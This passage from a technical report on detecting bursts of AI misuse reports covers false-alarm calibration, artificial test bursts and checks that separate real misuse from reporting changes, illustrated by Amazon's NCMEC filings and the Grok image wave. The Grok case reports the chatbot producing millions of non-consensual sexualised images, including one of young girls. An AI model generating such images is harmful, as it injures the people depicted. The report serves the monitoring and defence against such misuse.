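All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the stream, so the provider should test the finished detector on a quiet period not used to build it. With two years of data, the provider can use the first year to estimate the baseline and φ and set the threshold, then test the detector on the second. The detector must run through the second year one day at a time, using only the reports available each evening.

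At a nominal level of 0.01, 365 independent days should produce 3.65 alarms on average. The probability of 12 or more is about 0.04%, so a detector that produces 12 isolated alarms is almost certainly faulty. The probability of eight or more is 3%, which is low enough to justify looking for a fault.

When alarms come in runs, the same count is much weaker evidence. Suppose the average is still 3.65 alarm days a year, but they come in runs of random length averaging three days. The probability of 12 or more alarm days is then about 6%. The provider should therefore merge alarms that are close in time and share cells into runs, and compare the number of runs with its budget.

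One year of data is too little to measure the rate of a rare event precisely. Four runs in a year are compatible with a true rate from 1 to 10 a year, and a year with none is compatible with a rate of 3. If the true rate is twice the nominal one, a cut-off of eight alarms at the 0.01 level detects the fault less than half the time. Repeating the test at the looser 0.05 level helps. At the nominal rate, 18 alarms are then expected, and a cut-off of 27 detects a doubling about 95% of the time, if days are independent. The looser test can't reveal a fault that affects only the most extreme scores, so the provider needs both tests.

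Too few alarms can also indicate a fault. *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* replayed past cases from ten US states. After merging overlapping signals, it found 39 at the 0.05 level, seven of which also passed 0.01. Independent daily tests at 0.05 would have given about 900 alarms if every state supplied five full years of data. Merging accounts for part of the gap, and much of the rest is probably because the disease is rare, since the typical signal contained only three to six cases. None of the 39 signals matched a cluster that health departments had already identified, so a detector can stay well within its alarm budget without finding anything useful.

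If the provider changes the detector after it fails the test, the test year is no longer independent. The provider then needs fresh data, or at least a part of the year that it had set aside.

### Artificial bursts

To measure what the detector can find, the provider adds artificial bursts to the quiet period, as Neill did with hospital visits and drugstore sales. The bursts should differ in size and shape. For the example stream, they could include:

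- rises of 30%, 60% and 130%
- bursts in one cell, in one harm category, in one language, and in ten cells that no window groups together
- one-day spikes, sudden rises that last a week, and slow climbs over a month

*Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* describes a simulation of legionellosis in which a threshold of 100 days balanced speed and false signals well but missed a small outbreak that developed slowly.

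If the stream counts raw reports, the provider should build each artificial burst from whole incidents, drawing the number of reports per incident from past data. Adding the same number of independent reports would make the bursts unrealistically smooth. The artificial reports should have the same delays as real ones, and the bursts should start on random days so that the test covers weekends and releases.

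For each type of burst, the provider records the share of bursts detected, the delay until the first alarm, and how closely the flagged cells match the affected ones. The provider also needs to assign each missed burst a fixed delay, such as the full length of the burst. Otherwise, a detector that finds only the easiest bursts will appear to be the fastest.

Some added bursts will appear to be detected only because a false alarm happened at the same time. If days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is about 30% at a daily threshold of 0.05 and 4% at 0.0055. To exclude these coincidences, the provider can run the detector on the same days with and without the added reports and count only the alarms that the burst caused.

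The match between an alarm and a burst has two parts: the share of flagged cells that belong to the burst, and the share of the burst's cells that are flagged. Suppose a burst affects fraud reports in all ten languages, but the alarm flags all five harm categories in Spanish and Portuguese. Two of the ten flagged cells are correct, and they cover two of the ten affected cells. The burst counts as found, but reviewers would start with the wrong reports. Measuring the match also addresses Tango's complaint that the average run length doesn't account for location.

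### False alarms that fall unevenly

Even a detector with the right overall false-alarm rate can raise most of its false alarms in a few places. Guttmann, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial heterogeneity of type I error for local cluster detection tests*, simulated birth defects in 221 areas of Auvergne, France. They made 20,000 datasets for each of two levels of risk, with independent Poisson counts and no real clusters. Kulldorff's scan, set to a 5% significance level, found a false cluster in 5.11% of the datasets at one risk level and 5.06% at the other.

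To see where the false clusters fell, Guttmann and colleagues gave each cluster one point and divided it equally among the areas it contained. With an even spread, every area would receive 0.452% of the points. At the lower level of risk, the shares ranged from 0.09% to 1.03%. Some of that variation is chance, since there were about 1,000 false clusters, but the shares clearly declined from the centre of the map to its edge. An area's population had no significant effect on its share.

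Central areas have neighbours on every side, so they probably fall inside more of the circles that the scan tests. Similarly, in a misuse stream, a group of ordinary-looking prompts may be close to many other groups and appear in dozens of windows, while an unusual kind of prompt appears in only a few. Guttmann and colleagues suggest taking a cluster at the edge of a map more seriously because clusters rarely arise there by chance. The same would apply to an alarm about an isolated group of prompts.

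Correlated reports also make false-alarm rates uneven across categories. If the provider uses a φ of 4 everywhere but one category's true φ is 8, a window in that category will pass the per-window threshold for a 200-window scan about 28 times as often as it should.

Two or three false alarms a year are too few to reveal such a pattern. The provider can simulate thousands of quiet days with shared effects and batches, and divide the points among cells as Guttmann and colleagues did. It can also record the top window on every real quiet day, even if its score is below the threshold, which gives 365 locations a year.

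Three patterns in these records usually point to a fault in the detector:

- **Alarms on the same weekday.** If five of eight runs start on the same weekday, chance is an unlikely explanation, with a probability of about 1.6%. Reviewers may be filing the weekend's reports on Monday, or the expected count may use one weekday pattern for sources that need several.
- **Alarms always in the largest category.** The detector probably uses a φ estimated from small cells, so the provider should estimate it again for each window size.
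- **Alarms after every release.** With six releases a year, the weeks that follow them cover 11.5% of days. If four of six runs start in those weeks, the probability under an even spread is about 0.2%. The baseline then needs a release effect, or the reference distribution needs wider swings for those weeks.

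## Telling a misuse burst from a change in reporting

Even a well-calibrated alarm shows only that reports have risen beyond their usual variation. The scan cannot show whether people are reporting events more readily, using the system more, or causing harm in a larger share of uses, because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count of incidents mixes all three.

Suppose the fraud window holds 110 reports one morning instead of the expected 40. With a φ of 4, the corrected score is 10.3, and the p-value is about 0.0006 after multiplying by 200 windows. Chance probably doesn't explain the count, but several causes other than misuse could. Reviewers can check for these in a fixed order, quickest first, and rescore the reports that remain unexplained after each check.

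### The order of checks

Late and bulk filing are the first explanations to check because the reports' dates and senders reveal them. If 50 of the 110 reports came in a single police referral covering the past two months, the other 60 have a corrected score of 1.1, which is too low to raise an alarm.

Old incidents can look new when editors add them to a database late. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 108 incidents that editors added to the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026. By their listed dates, 45 of them happened before November 2025, including one in 2020. Five of the seven incidents numbered 1348 to 1354 involve sexual deepfakes of school pupils and happened between October 2024 and October 2025. Editors probably filed these five together, so a scan by filing date could wrongly flag them as a sudden wave in schools.

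Next, the provider checks its change log for the dates of any changes to the classifier or reporting form. If the classifier changed, the provider can run the previous version on the same day's conversations. If the old version flags 42 conversations and the new one flags 110, the update explains the alarm. The provider can also compare users' complaints, which a classifier update doesn't affect.

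A new reporting form or legal duty usually makes the count jump on a known date and stay high. Online platforms sent NCMEC's CyberTipline 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. The REPORT Act made such reports compulsory between those years, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the law.

News coverage takes longer to assess. If a story has only prompted people to complain, many complaints will describe events from before it appeared, and the number of reports per incident will rise, while classifier flags per conversation should stay level. But readers can also learn a technique from a story, so the alarm should not be closed just because a story appeared the same day. If flags rise after publication and new accounts are trying the technique described, the story has probably caused real misuse.

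To check whether growth in use explains a rise in reports, the provider divides reports by conversations or active users in the same cells. If reports and use have both doubled, the system is no more dangerous per use. There may still be twice as many victims, so the provider may need more reviewers even if it doesn't need a new filter.

Organised false reporting is harder to spot. People might file invented complaints to get a rival's app banned, or to keep reviewers busy while a real campaign runs elsewhere. Signs include new accounts, near-identical wording and complaints concentrated on a few targets. None of these is proof, since a victims' group may also organise its members to complain. The best evidence is in the provider's logs, which should contain the output described in any genuine complaint.

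Reviewing a small sample of complaints can show whether the extra ones are false. Suppose reviewers normally confirm 80% of fraud complaints, and a window has 64 complaints instead of the usual 40. If the 24 extra complaints are false, reviewers would confirm only about half of the 64. In a random sample of 20, they would confirm 12 or fewer about 90% of the time if the extra complaints are false, but only about 1% of the time if the extra complaints are as reliable as usual.

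The provider should conclude that misuse has risen only after these checks. It should then be able to point to more confirmed incidents, more accounts involved and a higher rate per use, preferably in both complaints and classifier flags. The checks are for explaining an alarm and shouldn't delay the response. If the first ten reports show people losing money to the same scam, the provider should close the accounts at once and finish the checks afterwards.

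### News counts against collision records

California's mandatory collision records provide a rare test of news-based counts. Monthly vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly with the California records (r = 0.123). Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month in both series to a phase, such as "rapid expansion", and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covers incidents outside California and many kinds of event besides collisions.

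The comparison is clearer for the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's officially recorded collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the average level of vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage.

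That rise amounts to roughly two extra incidents in half a year and is far from significant (p = 0.705 after correction for multiple tests), so the database offers no real evidence of an increase. More seriously, it shows no trace of a fall that is obvious in the official records. That fall does not mean that Cruise's cars had become safer per mile, because the company had stopped driving them.

No official count of deepfakes exists for comparison. The estimated effect of search interest is a rate ratio of 1.88 per standard deviation (95% interval 0.85 to 4.2; p = 0.121), so the data are compatible with anything from a 15% fall in the rate to a fourfold rise.

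However, the p-value may understate the evidence, because the model assumed about twice the variance observed in the data. Scaling the standard errors down to match gives a p-value of about 0.025. Even then, the direction of the effect would be unclear, because searching for "deepfake" may lead people to report more incidents, but a serious incident also leads people to search.

### A million reports from one company

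Amazon's bulk filing produced most of the rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, examines the first half of 2025, when companies filed 485,000 such reports. Amazon filed 380,000 of them. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies used for different things. Amazon's reports came from checking the training data for its AI models against hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images, and none involved AI-generated material. A *New York Times* headline nevertheless said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and the press release for a US Senate bill cited the article.

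Amazon later reviewed the matches by hand. Of the 1,098,047 reports it had filed from training data in 2025, it retracted 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives and confirmed 4,376. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so its increase accounts for about three-quarters of the total rise in AI-related reports.

A scan of reports would have raised an alarm. The daily average rose from 183 in 2024 to about 2,680 in the first half of 2025, which gives a Poisson score of about 4,700 for a single day. Dividing by a φ of 100 would still leave a score of 47. Correcting for overdispersion cannot prevent an alarm like this, because the number of reports rose far beyond its usual variation.

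Sorting the reports by sender would have explained most of the rise within minutes. Amazon was filing about 2,100 a day, OpenAI about 410, and all other senders together about 170. If Amazon's reports in 2024 all carried the AI label, the remaining senders, including OpenAI, averaged about 100 a day that year. So there was probably still a rise to investigate, though a far smaller one.

A scan of incidents would have shown nothing from Amazon, because none of its reports recorded misuse of a model. But NCMEC could not have worked this out from the reports, which it told Pfefferkorn included neither the files nor the hashes. It also said it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable. When one sender accounts for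 most of an alarm, the useful check is to ask that sender what changed.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's full-year figures, published two months later, make that less certain. The categories covering reports from other senders add up to about 330,000. About 105,000 of those reports came in the first half of the year, so more than twice as many must have come in the second half.

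According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 of the reports from other senders involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. About 145,000 of these were in one category, the use of AI tools to alter abuse files without prompts. Another 133,000 reports did not contain enough information to tell how AI was involved. Either a single company's new detection rule or a real increase could produce the concentration in one category. Monthly counts for each sender and category would help decide between these explanations.

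### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph in someone else's post. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. The *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, a 14-fold rise.

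They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the sexualised share at 65%, or about three million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's table, which shows 12,995 such images in a sample of 20,000. With a sample that large, random error is below one percentage point. The estimates probably differ mostly because of definitions, since the campaign group also counted men and children.

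Late filing, a new form and false complaints cannot explain this rise, because the counts are of images, not reports about them. Growth in use is harder to rule out. A provider that measured use by the number of images generated would have expected 14 times as many sexualised images as before, so its scan would have raised no alarm if the sexualised share had stayed the same.

The share before the wave is unclear. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, analysed 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. That is close to the estimates for the wave, but the last two days of the sample belong to the wave and may have supplied most of the images. Active users are a better measure of use because the misuse inflates their number less directly. X's head of product reported record engagement in early January, but a 14-fold rise in users over nine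 days is implausible on a network that size. The wave is therefore a strong candidate for a real burst.

xAI could have detected it easily. If image counts stand in for classifier flags, the daily average went from about 35,000 to 489,000. Even with a φ of 10,000, which would mean that ordinary days typically differ from expectation by more than 50%, one such day scores 84.

Regulators received far weaker evidence. On 9 January, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said Grok reports had risen from "almost none to several" over a couple of weeks. Its commissioner also said that reports had doubled since late 2025, according to Cyber Daily. If the count rose from one to six, the Poisson score is 5.8, just below the 6.1 needed with 200 windows. If it doubled from three to six, the score is only 1.2.

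Pooling complaints would have helped. If ten regulators had each seen complaints rise from three to six, their combined score would have been 11.6. Ofcom, the British counterpart of eSafety, wrote early on 9 January, Australian time, to ask what eSafety could share about the reports it had received, according to letters that eSafety (2026) released. It was still 8 January in Britain, and X restricted image generation to paying users that same day.

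A scan of incidents would have done worse, because the AI Incident Database records the whole wave as a single incident, Incident 1329, one of the 108 additions in Atherton's list. The database attaches 28 reports to it, about as many as all deepfake incidents together normally receive in a month. If all 28 had arrived in one month on top of the usual number, the Poisson score would have been about 12. Dividing by 3.8, the lowest possible φ for deepfake reports, reduces the score to about 3, too low for an alarm.

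The OECD's monitor split the same wave into at least six entries, from *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) on 3 January to *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) on 3 February. Six entries in a month would be hard to notice among 10 to 30 a day, and neither a count of one nor a count of six reflects the millions of images involved. Mengesha and colleagues address this problem by estimating how many harms each entry represents. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, 12 entries from 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

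Misuse continued at a lower level after X tightened its rules. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had generated an image. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. Excluding 57 requests for images apparently of the users themselves lowers the share to 2.94%. These shares are not comparable with the January estimates, which used broader definitions and counted images rather than conversations.

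The cases came from 839 users. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of them, and the 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56.2%. From these figures, the batch formula gives a φ of at least 8.7 for the whole period. The daily counts averaged 41. On the worst day, slightly more than 6% of conversations were abusive, or about 81 cases if the number of conversations was average. That gives a Poisson score of 15, which falls to 1.7 when divided by 8.7. The right φ for one day may be lower, because some users spread their requests over several days. A provider could check whether that day was a burst by counting the users responsible.

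### When correction hides real spread

The most serious objection to correcting a scan for correlated reports is that misuse itself can spread by copying. Grok posted its altered images publicly, where other users could see them and make similar requests. If a model treats all clustering as background, the scan may miss this kind of spread, which the provider needs to catch.

Suppose 20 fraud attempts a day start independently and half of all attempts are copies, so the branching ratio n is 0.5 and the total is 40 a day. If n rises to 0.7, the total settles at 67. With the long-run φ of 4, each day at that level adds 1.8 to the corrected score, and the scan raises an alarm on the fourth day. But if the provider re-estimates φ from the new data, φ rises to 11 and the alarm comes on the tenth day. If the expected count also rises to 67, there is no alarm. The objection therefore holds for any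 model that is continually refitted to the days it is testing.

One response is to estimate the usual amount of copying from quiet periods only, because past bursts in the baseline would hide later ones. The estimate would then stay fixed while an alarm is under investigation.

This reply has a limit, because a period without a burst can still contain abuse. A detector fitted to Grok's February and March data would treat about 41 abusive conversations a day as normal. It could find a new wave but would never raise an alarm about the steady abuse, so the provider has to track that level separately and try to reduce it.

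The provider should also write down, before any alarm, which kinds of clustering count as harmless, so that an inconvenient alarm is harder to explain away. Several complaints about one scam, a bulk referral and a run of news articles are clusters of reporting, so the provider can merge them or include them in the reference distribution. Users who copy a prompt are committing separate acts of misuse, so their reports should stay separate. The provider might include the usual level of copying in the reference distribution for less serious categories, but leave it out for sexual images of children and accept more alarms.

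Some reports are too serious to wait for a statistical test. A separate severity rule should send any credible report of an emergency, such as a child in danger, straight to a reviewer, even if it is the only report that day. NCMEC already escalates urgent reports this way, and in 2025 it passed more than 53,000 of them to the police, about 0.25% of its total. At that rate, a provider with 200 reports a day would average one urgent case every two days.

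Such a rule might have helped with Grok. In an apology quoted by Cyber Daily, the chatbot's account acknowledged that it had posted an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing on 28 December, three days before the wave took off. A scan would not have flagged a single report of that image, but the report could have led xAI to restrict the feature before requests from millions of people produced the wave.

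The rule needs a severity scale that measures harm to people. Abraham and colleagues used ratings of national security impact for their 75 vehicle incidents, and none had the top rating of "severe", although they note that known fatal crashes should have ranked higher. A rule based on those ratings would have missed the fatal crashes. The rule also needs a quick check of the provider's logs, because someone who wants to waste reviewers' time could invent one serious report more easily than a hundred ordinary ones.
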